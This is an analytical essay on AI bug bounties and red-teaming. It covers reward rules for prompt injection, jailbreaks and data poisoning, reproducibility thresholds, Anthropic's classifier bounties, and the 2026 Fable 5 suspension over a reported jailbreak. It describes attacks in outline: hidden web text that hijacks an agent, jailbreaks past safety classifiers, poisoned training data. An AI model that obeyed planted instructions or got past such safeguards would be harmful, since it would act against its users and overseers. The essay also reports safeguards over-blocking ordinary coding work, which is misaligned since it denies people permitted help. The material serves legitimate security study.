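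If Microsoft's staff do see Copilot order the coffee, they grade the flaw. The 2024 version of the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker act on another user's behalf without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click on something first. An attacker who can only influence what the model writes has found a "content-related issue". Microsoft then sets the reward by severity and by the quality of the report. For the category that includes prompt injection, the current amounts are:

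| What the hidden instruction achieves | Likely grade | Reward, from a poor report to an excellent one |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot orders the coffee by itself | Critical | $2,000 to $8,000 |
| Copilot orders the coffee after the user clicks | Important | $1,250 to $4,000 |
| Copilot recommends the coffee | Content-related issue | Normally nothing |

These are the lowest amounts in Microsoft's table. The $30,000 reward is for two old kinds of software flaw that can let an attacker run code on the company's systems. An injection could earn more than $8,000 if it also exposed private information, because Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for.

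Companies grade jailbreaks differently because the harm is in the text the model produces. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers to its biological questions are, and pays on a sliding scale. OpenAI's 2025 contest was closer to pass/fail. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

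Payment is at the company's discretion in all of these programmes, even after staff have confirmed a flaw. xAI tells researchers that it has no obligation to reward any submission and caps most damages they could recover from it at $200. In its earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google said it could not pay people in places under sanctions, such as Iran and Cuba, and no longer paid anyone in Russia because of administrative difficulties. A few terms favour the researcher. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgraded. When it raised its security rewards in November 2026, it also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

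In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a security researcher who reported several ways to attack Grok through prompt injection, including some that could leak users' information. The researcher answered xAI's questions for weeks. xAI then closed every report as "Informational", a rating for which it pays nothing, and the researcher published the flaws. This is one side's account, but it shows how much payment depends on how severe the company considers a flaw. Microsoft rates an injection that leaks another user's data as at least important.

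### Why prompt injection can earn money and jailbreaks usually can't

The rules for OpenAI's original bounty excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. In March 2026, OpenAI still considered whether a flaw had a discrete fix. Its Safety Bug Bounty may reward flaws outside its listed categories, but only if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

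Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a problem, and it is difficult to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be impossible. In October 2025, when Google gave AI its own programme, Kotsovinos and Flynn added a practical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The feedback buttons inside Google's products record the model's version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem.

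The lack of a discrete fix can't be the whole explanation, because prompt injection has no discrete fix either, and companies still pay for it when it does enough damage. David C argued for the NCSC that it may never be fully preventable. According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI programme excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data. Google will pay for an injection that empties somebody's calendar because it changes the victim's account.

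This distinction has a good practical basis. If hidden text can make an assistant buy coffee, the company may be unable to stop the model from following the text, but engineers can make the assistant ask before it spends money. With a jailbreak, the harmful result is often the answer itself, so there is no later step at which to ask for permission. The shopper who never wanted Brindlemoor also has an obvious complaint against the company, while a user who talks a chatbot into being rude to him asked for that result. OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for are rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine.

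Neither point holds for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen does so in their own session but may harm people elsewhere. A company can also put a separate safety classifier between the model and the user, and retrain it when an attack gets through. Anthropic's biology programme pays specifically for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers.

Critics such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that academics and bug hunters had consistently asked Google to include jailbreaks in its programme. They said the company would give grants to particular researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to measure their effects and recognise duplicates. Google's programme still excluded jailbreaks a year later.

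The private bounties are a fairly good answer to Google's objections. OpenAI's 2025 contest covered one model and ten questions. It offered two large rewards, each paid only once, to the first to succeed. So it didn't matter whether the number of possible jailbreaks was infinite, and OpenAI's staff didn't have to decide whether two winning prompts were really the same. The drawback is that someone who later finds a quite different universal jailbreak may get nothing, so people have less reason to look for one.

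Two other programmes reward a wider range of attacks. IBM invites researchers to attack its Granite models and has offered up to $100,000 in total. Its staff use the successful attacks to generate new training data, so a report can be useful even if it reveals nothing an engineer could fix. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sets out a bounty run by Mozilla for flaws in other companies' models. The bounty pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and covers models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It excludes some attacks, such as getting around the Claude models' safeguards on illegal drugs.

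0DIN's price list shows that an organisation can define, check and price ordinary jailbreaks. It doesn't show that buying them makes the models safer, because Mozilla can't retrain somebody else's model. The low price also suggests that such jailbreaks are plentiful. A thousand dollars is reasonable for a trick that many people could find in an afternoon, while the same buyer offers $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. A developer that promised to buy every narrow jailbreak at a high price might well keep paying for rewordings of the same idea, so the companies' case against an unlimited offer is sound. It is much weaker against paying for jailbreaks that are universal, concern a serious harm and pass a published test. Outside biology, hardly any company has made a standing public offer for those. OpenAI says only that it runs private campaigns on certain types of harm from time to time.

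### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for prompt injections that take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Most of the other programmes require a flaw to be reproducible but don't say how often, so OpenAI deserves some credit for giving testers a specific threshold, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

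A hidden instruction that succeeds in 20% of attempts fails the rule, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In prompt injection, the attacker often doesn't have to try again, because he can leave the text on a web page and wait. If 1,000 people's agents read the page, he can expect to hijack about 200.

OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tries used to measure the 50%, and a short test can easily give the wrong result. The table shows what would happen if staff ran each attack ten times and accepted those that worked at least five times.

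| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of passing the ten-run test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | 3% |
| 40% | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 83% |

A flaw that exactly meets the 50% standard would fail this test 38% of the time, and one that falls well short, at 40%, would pass almost as often. With 100 runs, the 50% flaw would still pass only about half the time, but the 40% flaw would pass less than 3% of the time.

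A threshold is sensible for two reasons. The first is the work of checking reports. Brown and Jaycox's staff had no way of knowing when to give up on a flaw that appears once in a hundred tries, and they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company with thousands of reports can't do that by hand for all of them. The second is that a high threshold encourages testers to work out what makes an attack succeed. An attack may work on 20% of attempts because one user in five has a certain setting switched on. A tester who finds the setting can report an attack that works nearly every time for those users, and engineers will learn much more from that report.

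But staff can confirm flaws that appear much less than 50% of the time. If a flaw appears in 20% of attempts, they will usually see it within ten tries, and about 99% of the time within 20. A program can run these tests automatically. A lower threshold, with the number of runs stated, would still exclude flaws that appear only once in a hundred tries.

It would make more sense for reliability to affect the size of a reward than to be a condition for getting one. An attack that copies a victim's whole mailbox one time in five is worse than one that reveals a first name three times in five, yet only the second meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. Google's older rules for abuse reports offered up to $13,337 for a problem with high impact and high probability, and $1,337 if the probability was low. Google's "probability" isn't quite the same as a success rate, because it covered the obstacles an attacker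 would face and the chance that the victim would notice, but a tester with a dangerous, unreliable attack could still expect something. OpenAI may apply its rule more flexibly than the wording suggests, and it can move a report to the security bounty, where the announcement mentions no such threshold.

### Does anyone pay for poisoning?

Google's 2023 bug bounty criteria covered, in principle, backdoors in its models and attacks that tampered with training data to change the output a victim saw, but only if that output then changed the victim's account or data. A poisoned assistant that ordered Brindlemoor coffee by itself might have qualified, but not one that only praised the coffee to millions of people. The rules Google published for its abuse bounty in 2025 had the same clause. SecurityWeek's summary of the newer AI programme doesn't mention poisoning, but it includes lasting manipulation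 of a victim's "AI environment", which could cover some cases.

Microsoft has moved away from paying for reports of data poisoning. Its 2024 classification rated data poisoning as critical whenever the affected model made decisions about other users or produced content they would see. Under that definition, even poisoning a model to flatter a coffee brand might have counted as critical. In September 2025, Microsoft removed the whole "model manipulation" category, which included data poisoning, from the Copilot bounty's reward table. It said it was matching the table to its severity classification, which implies that the classification had changed too.

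Mozilla's 0DIN, which is separate from the companies that build the models, makes the clearest offer to pay for reports of poisoned training data. Its price list gives $5,000 for content manipulation, a category that includes such poisoning. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has no category for poisoning, and Anthropic's biology programme pays only for jailbreaks.

A researcher would struggle to produce the proof needed to claim such a reward. To demonstrate that poisoning works on a commercial model, they would have to get harmful text into its training data, wait months for the company to train and release it, and then show that the text had changed the model's behavior. This would be an attack on a product that other people use, and the companies tell testers not to harm their users. The researcher could instead look for poison that somebody else has planted, but this is hard to do through chat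 alone, and the companies withhold the training data and weights of their leading models.

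## Does paying outside researchers make AI systems safer?

Paying outsiders has made at least some safeguards stronger. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which used attacks from its 2024 bounty to retrain a safety classifier and cut the success rate of later attacks by a factor of about 20. Other companies have published much less about what outsiders found or what they fixed. Bounties became more expensive to run in 2026 because AI tools let people send reports faster than companies could check them.

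### The arguments

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by Patrick Levermore, sets out most of the arguments on both sides. A bounty can bring in more testers than a company could hire, with more varied backgrounds and less reason to go easy on the product. Someone who finds a jailbreak can earn money from it lawfully instead of selling it to criminals or posting it online. Newcomers can show their skills, which may lead to a job. A company that offers a large reward also publicly shows confidence in its safeguards, because it will have to pay if they are weak.

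However, a company may be unable to fix the flaws it pays to learn about. The money also encourages people to practise getting dangerous answers out of a model. The best testers may ignore the rewards if they can earn more elsewhere, while staff still have to read worthless reports from everybody else. Rethink Priorities also worried that people might sell a striking jailbreak privately to the company instead of posting it where politicians could see it.

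### What the programmes have found

Anthropic has published the most detail about its bounty. About 800 people applied in 2024, and the company invited 405, partly for their experience and ethical judgement. Of those, 183 were active, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

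Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. But the bounty did pay for partial successes. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, nine of the 113 reports described attacks that got answers to more than six questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

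Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with answers that earned points by being very long. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak was actually a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic could use both discoveries, although neither was a weakness in the classifier. The system was also a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance is weak evidence about a product people would want to use.

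Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. Anthropic added prizes two days after the challenge opened, and all four winners finished on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours of work, and 50 on average. They might well have finished that late without prizes, so the timing doesn't show that the money made the difference.

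The table compares these results with those of other programmes, including the early months of OpenAI's security bounty. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* describes those months. The totals for OpenAI's two bounties are calculated from average rewards.

| Programme | People or entries | Result | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | 1,500 entries | 20 prizes | $10,000 in credits |
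| OpenAI security bounty, to mid-June 2023 | Over 4,500 sign-ups | 50 accepted flaws | About $39,000 |
| Google's bounty for generative AI, first year | Over 140 reports | About one in six led to a fix | Not given |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, 2024 | 183 active testers | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
| Anthropic public challenge, 2025 | 339 participants | Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
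| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, to June 2026 | Not given | Six rewards | Perhaps $2,000 |

The Feedback Contest, which asked for examples of bad answers from ChatGPT, cost about $7 in credits per entry. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mostly blamed how the company had set up the contest. The researcher thought future entrants should submit several examples of the same problem, to help show whether a bad answer was a fluke.

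### Whether the companies fixed the flaws

A bounty makes a system safer only if somebody acts on the reports. Anthropic tested the effect of doing so with about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 bounty, split by date into two halves. It trained a classifier on variations that language models wrote of the attacks in the earlier half, then tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but releasing it to the public could take days.

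This is good evidence that companies can fix jailbreaks quickly, at least when a separate classifier does the blocking. It probably overstates the benefit, because the later attacks came from the same group of testers and were aimed at the old classifier, while a new attacker would adapt to the new one. The repair also increased the share of questions the classifier wrongly blocked in one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to fix attacks that reveal a more basic weakness.

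In a later, larger change, Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one reading requests and the other reading answers, with a single classifier that reads them together. Bounty participants had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system, including four that worked on all the questions and took an average of 27 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants found two in the replacement. Only one of those worked on all the questions, and it took 100 hours. But participants sent the replacement about a third as many queries. With that few queries, they would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about 21% of the time even if the replacement were no better than the old system.

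At Google, one in six of the 140 reports led to a fix, or about 23 fixes in a year. Brown and Jaycox count these fixes as a success, and the number of fixes is a more useful measure than the number of reports or the money paid.

The evidence so far doesn't prove that Anthropic needed to pay a crowd. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US and UK governments' testing institutes also found vulnerabilities in several versions of the company's classifiers before release. For one version, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks where the bounty's participants had found none. Paid outsiders are therefore useful alongside specialist teams but a poor replacement for them.

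### Whether the rewards are large enough

In May 2025, Anthropic's bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. The company reasoned that a skilled tester might need 50 hours to find a good one, so the top reward was worth $520 an hour to someone who succeeded. Averaged over all participants' time, the 2024 bounty paid about $20 an hour and the public challenge about $15, and most entrants in the challenge earned nothing. A tester who estimates a one in ten chance of winning $26,000 after 50 hours can expect $52 an hour, which many security consultants would turn down.

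People take part anyway, and records from ordinary software bounties help explain why. Rethink Priorities cites HackerOne surveys in which users ranked learning new skills above money. Between 2018 and 2021, annual payouts on the platform rose from $23.5 million to about $57 million, but registered users rose from 166,000 to 1 million, so the average payout per user fell from $142 to $57. Fewer than 1% of accounts had ever earned a cash prize, while the top 22 hackers had each earned more than $1 million in total.

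These figures do not isolate the effect of reward size, because much else changed over those years. They suggest that a bounty can attract many people at little cost but depend on very few of them. OpenAI's security bounty showed a similar pattern in mid-2023, with one accepted flaw for every 90 people who had signed up and an average reward of about $786. By March 2026 the recent average was $591, according to Quinn, although OpenAI had raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. A higher maximum may attract a few exceptional people, but it makes little difference to what most successful testers receive.

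Evidence from software also supports the argument for variety. In a 2013 study cited by Rethink Priorities, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner argued that bounties were a more cost-effective way to find vulnerabilities than the alternatives. Their data included 31 awards from Google's Chrome team for bugs it considered clever or novel. One outsider's attack led the team to review a whole component, where it found several more flaws.

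That benefit probably applies to AI too, since the 2024 bounty exposed faults in Anthropic's grading and delivery software as well as in its classifier. The finding about cost is harder to apply, because a jailbreak that a company has paid for and trained against may work again once someone rewords it.

It is less certain whether bounties can compete with criminal buyers. Anthropic planned to have contractors look for universal jailbreaks on black markets, and to consider raising its rewards if jailbreaks were selling there for more than the bounty paid. A lawful reward can be lower than the criminal price and still compete, because a criminal seller risks being caught and any buyer might report the jailbreak. But a criminal can sell the same jailbreak many times, and eight sales at $3,500 would bring in more than Anthropic's top reward at the time. The bounty also offers no alternative to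 someone who isn't accepted into the program or whose jailbreak concerns a harm it doesn't cover.

An unclaimed reward suggests strong safeguards only if capable people have tried to claim it. Anthropic published the hours people spent trying, which lets readers judge this. When a company announces a large reward but never says how many people tried for it, readers have very little evidence to judge by.

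### Six rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty seems to have paid out very little. A few days after the public launch in March 2026, Quinn found that it had rewarded two flaws, at an average of $500. By June, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewards and gave an average of $250 for the previous three months, which is the programme's minimum. If the four later rewards averaged $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. The essay dates the programme from July 2025, which would imply an even lower rate of rewards, but at least four of the six came in roughly the three months after the public launch.

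According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has accepted or rejected, or why.

The models probably have more than a few flaws, since entrants in Gray Swan's first contest broke models from every company, including OpenAI. But probably few of those flaws meet the bounty's terms, including the 50% rule. OpenAI may also have moved some serious flaws to its security bounty, where they would not count among the six.

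OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how many reports it received and why it rejected them. If only 20 people had sent reports, the bounty would need more publicity or better rewards. If 2,000 had, and most had failed the 50% rule, the rule would be the obvious thing to change.

### Paying people to get dangerous answers

Bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks reward people for doing what the safeguards are meant to prevent. In 2024, Anthropic tried to limit the danger by choosing test questions whose answers would not be hazardous to spread. But its public challenge on chemical weapons had an automated grader that showed entrants whether an answer was detailed enough. This feedback would be valuable to a criminal because, as Anthropic acknowledged, a real attacker would normally have to follow the instructions to find out, which is much harder and slower.

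Improving a bounty can make this problem worse. In 2024, testers earned the bounty once an answer contained half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had no reason to continue. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail. The company learns more about the worst an attacker could do, but it also pays people to get more dangerous text.

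Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, gave Rethink Priorities the main argument on the other side. He said that if a model can be misused, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably discover how, and a bounty makes it more likely that well-meaning people find out first. He also thought it exceptionally rare for someone to learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime. Rice's company earns its income from bounties, but his first point is sound for a model that is already on sale, because attackers can test it whether or not anyone offers a reward. The point is much weaker for an unreleased model, because the bounty itself gives people access.

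### Too many reports

Rethink Priorities saw it as a strength that software bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. But by 2026, several large companies had more reports than they could handle.

Suppose an engineer paid $100 an hour takes an hour to check a report. If one report in six is useful, as in the first year of Google's AI bounty, the company spends $600 on checking for each useful report, before paying any reward. If one in 100 is useful, it spends $10,000. Meanwhile, reports have become much cheaper to produce. If an AI tool can write one for ten cents, 1,000 reports cost $100, and a single $250 reward would more than cover that cost.

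The code-hosting company GitHub first asked researchers to validate their findings and include a working demonstration, in GitHub's *Raising the bar*. That wasn't enough. In July 2026, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme with much higher rewards than the public one:

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
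| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers can qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Anyone whose HackerOne record falls below a set standard can send at most four reports until that record improves. These rules are sensible because very few participants find anything, and they still let newcomers take part. But they also make the reward depend on who found the flaw as well as how dangerous it is. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets a third of what an invited researcher would, and so has more reason to take it elsewhere.

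Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once, and it requires a working exploit or a reliable demonstration. According to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, Apple can pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions, and more than two pauses can lead to removal from the programme.

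The cap has also affected genuine researchers. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that a company called Bynario sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before it reached a limit. Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its reports. Researchers can ask for a higher limit.

In March 2026, Google began demanding better evidence from people reporting flaws in open-source software, because many AI-generated reports described imaginary ways of triggering a bug (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). It still froze its own open-source bounty in October. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google continues to accept reports about its software supply chain and expects to give an update on a redesigned programme in early 2027. In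 the meantime, it has encouraged researchers to try its other bounties. One of those covers its AI products, so some of the AI-generated reports may move there.

Genuine reports can also overwhelm companies. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, some of which Apple credited to Anthropic, and Bynario's founder said companies were "flooded by the sheer amount of bugs". The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme for open-source software, also paused new reports, and SecurityWeek described an imbalance between the number of reports and organisations' ability to deal with them. When a company already has more genuine flaws than it can repair, paying people to find more makes the queue longer without making the product safer, and the money would do more good if it went to repairs.

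Google paid outside researchers a record $17.1 million across its bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). It is shifting the money towards complex flaws that AI tools still struggle to find. That may work for only a short time because those tools are improving quickly.

Jailbreak bounties with fixed questions are better protected against a flood of worthless submissions, because a program can grade the answers. After its public challenge, Anthropic found that the grader had wrongly refused to assess some submissions, but rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of them. A thousand worthless jailbreaks would take up little staff time, provided testers can't fool the grader as they did in 2024. Bounties for hijacked agents are more exposed, because staff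 often have to rebuild the web page, email or account settings involved before they can tell whether an attack works.

### How the 2023 forecast has held up

Rethink Priorities recommended testing a few bounties at $50,000 to $500,000 each, plus one to six months of staff time. That advice looks good in hindsight. Anthropic's 2024 bounty and 2025 challenge offered prizes at the low end of that range and gave the company attacks it could train on and a better idea of how long its safeguards would last. Rethink Priorities also expected AI bounties to be less successful than software bounties because the flaws are harder to fix. This was too pessimistic about classifiers, which Anthropic can retrain in an afternoon, but reasonable about the models they protect.

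Companies have mostly not adopted the paper's preferred design, in which an independent organisation would decide which abilities were dangerous and offer the public up to $1 million for showing that a model had them. Instead, the developers choose the questions, decide who can take part and judge the results. The fear that testers would be silenced has also partly come true, since both of the large biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement.

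The greatest doubt in the report was whether bounties would still do more good than harm as models grew more dangerous. Testing might produce more harmful material or leak company secrets, while the benefit of training new testers would shrink. None of the published results describes a participant causing harm, but the companies that wrote them might not know of it, and few people had access to the most sensitive programmes.

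Whether bounties make AI systems safer probably depends on how fast the company can fix the flaws that testers find. If a tester finds a jailbreak in a public model and the company blocks it within Anthropic's target of one to ten days, criminals have less time to find and use the same method. If the company can't block it, the bounty has led to a working attack that one more person knows how to use. Such an attack becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, so a company should be confident that it can fix flaws before it invites people to look for them.

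Rethink Priorities wanted organisers to review every year whether public testing had become too dangerous and how much access was still safe. Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least annually, but its checks on the bounty cover the black-market price of jailbreaks and the number of active testers, not whether the testing itself is spreading dangerous knowledge.

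## What should happen to an AI system when a serious flaw is confirmed?

For most confirmed flaws, the company should repair the safeguard within a stated time and let someone independent check the repair. Withdrawing the whole system makes sense only if the flaw gives attackers something dangerous that they could not easily get elsewhere, and no narrower measure would contain it. People often disagree about which flaws are that serious. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about one report on Fable 5, and all its users lost access for 19 days.

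### From a patch to a withdrawal

The table lists six possible responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | What the company does | Cost to ordinary users | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Retrains a classifier or changes another safeguard | The new safeguard may block more harmless requests | Usually the company |
| Fix by a deadline | Repairs the flaw within a set time | The same, and worse if the company rushes | Usually the company, on its own timetable |
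| Public notice | Tells users that the flaw existed | Little, unless attackers learn of it before the repair | Usually the company |
| Tighter access | Limits the model, or its riskiest abilities, to approved people | Everyone else loses those abilities | The company or a government |
| Delayed release | Holds a new model back | Users wait | The company or a government |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Users lose it, including for harmless work | The company or a government |

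Companies still make most of these choices themselves. OpenAI decided how to change GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to give its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, "a voluntary framework". Other large developers have similar policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says they have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company that finds a serious flaw a week before a launch may have no rule requiring it to delay.

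Governments can impose the stronger measures. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The US government used export controls against Fable 5, which was the first time it had used them to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS. Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they govern who may use a technology, not what its maker must repair.

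Deadlines are more common for reporting an incident than for repairing a flaw, and a company could meet a reporting deadline without repairing anything. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, published a template safety policy that bases the deadline for reporting a serious incident on its severity. METR based a later version of the template mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers and partly on California's SB 53.

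Ordinary software offers a precedent for repair deadlines. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reports that in December 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave all federal agencies until December 24 to protect themselves against Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The agencies could install a corrected version that was already available. Customers of an online AI model can't repair it themselves, so a similar deadline would have to apply to the developer, which might not yet know how to fix the flaw.

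Poisoning calls for a different mix of responses. Suppose a developer confirms that poisoned data made its assistant praise Brindlemoor coffee. A classifier would be a poor fix because it would have to distinguish undeserved praise from an honest good review. The developer could return to an earlier version, retrain the model, or fine-tune it on clean data, which removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Public notice also matters more than it does for a jailbreak, because shoppers who took the advice have no other way to learn it was tainted.

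None of these measures affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A developer can stop offering the file, but it can't switch off those copies.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

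Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. CNAS writes that officials acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised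 AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need a way to establish users' nationality.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

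The model returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### Three accounts of how serious it was

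The government treated the finding as a threat to national security. If a jailbreak could turn a model this good at finding vulnerabilities into an attacker's tool, foreign adversaries might use it. In its best-known public description, which CNAS quotes, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to take the report seriously, but it doesn't show what the jailbreak let anyone do.

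Anthropic thought the finding was minor. On the day of the order, it said the vulnerabilities were already known and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new models from coming out (summarised in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export*, 2026). The company later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

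Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, gave a third account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code's security. The researchers then got results through ordinary defensive requests and turned those results by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders do the same work every day.

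Very few people could compare these accounts with the evidence. Anthropic had complained that the government's case rested on "verbal evidence", but it had a written research paper by the time it asked Moussouris for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. She acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet seen the paper.

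On the published facts, the order looks out of proportion. Moussouris and Anthropic agree that the technique produced routine defensive work and that other models could do the same. But neither is neutral, because Anthropic had a product to restore and chose Moussouris as its reader. The closest thing to an independent opinion came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, CAISI was judging the safeguards in general, and its opinion reached the public through Anthropic.

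Officials had some reason for caution in the first few days. A narrow jailbreak can lead to a broader one, and UK AISI had taken only about two days to get from single answers to some steps of longer attacks on the same model. It is much harder to see why the public had to go without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, once testers could check whether Haiku 4.5 produced the same code.

Moussouris had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, so she was wrong if blocking it counts as a fix, but she was right that defenders would get a worse model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and she feared that every US developer would now feel pressure to install oversensitive safeguards.

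Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, but even a small increase could affect many people. If one coding request in 100,000 used the reported technique and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the others, it would stop about 1,000 more harmless requests for each one it was meant to catch. The benefit may also be slight, because in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

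### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It had begun work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

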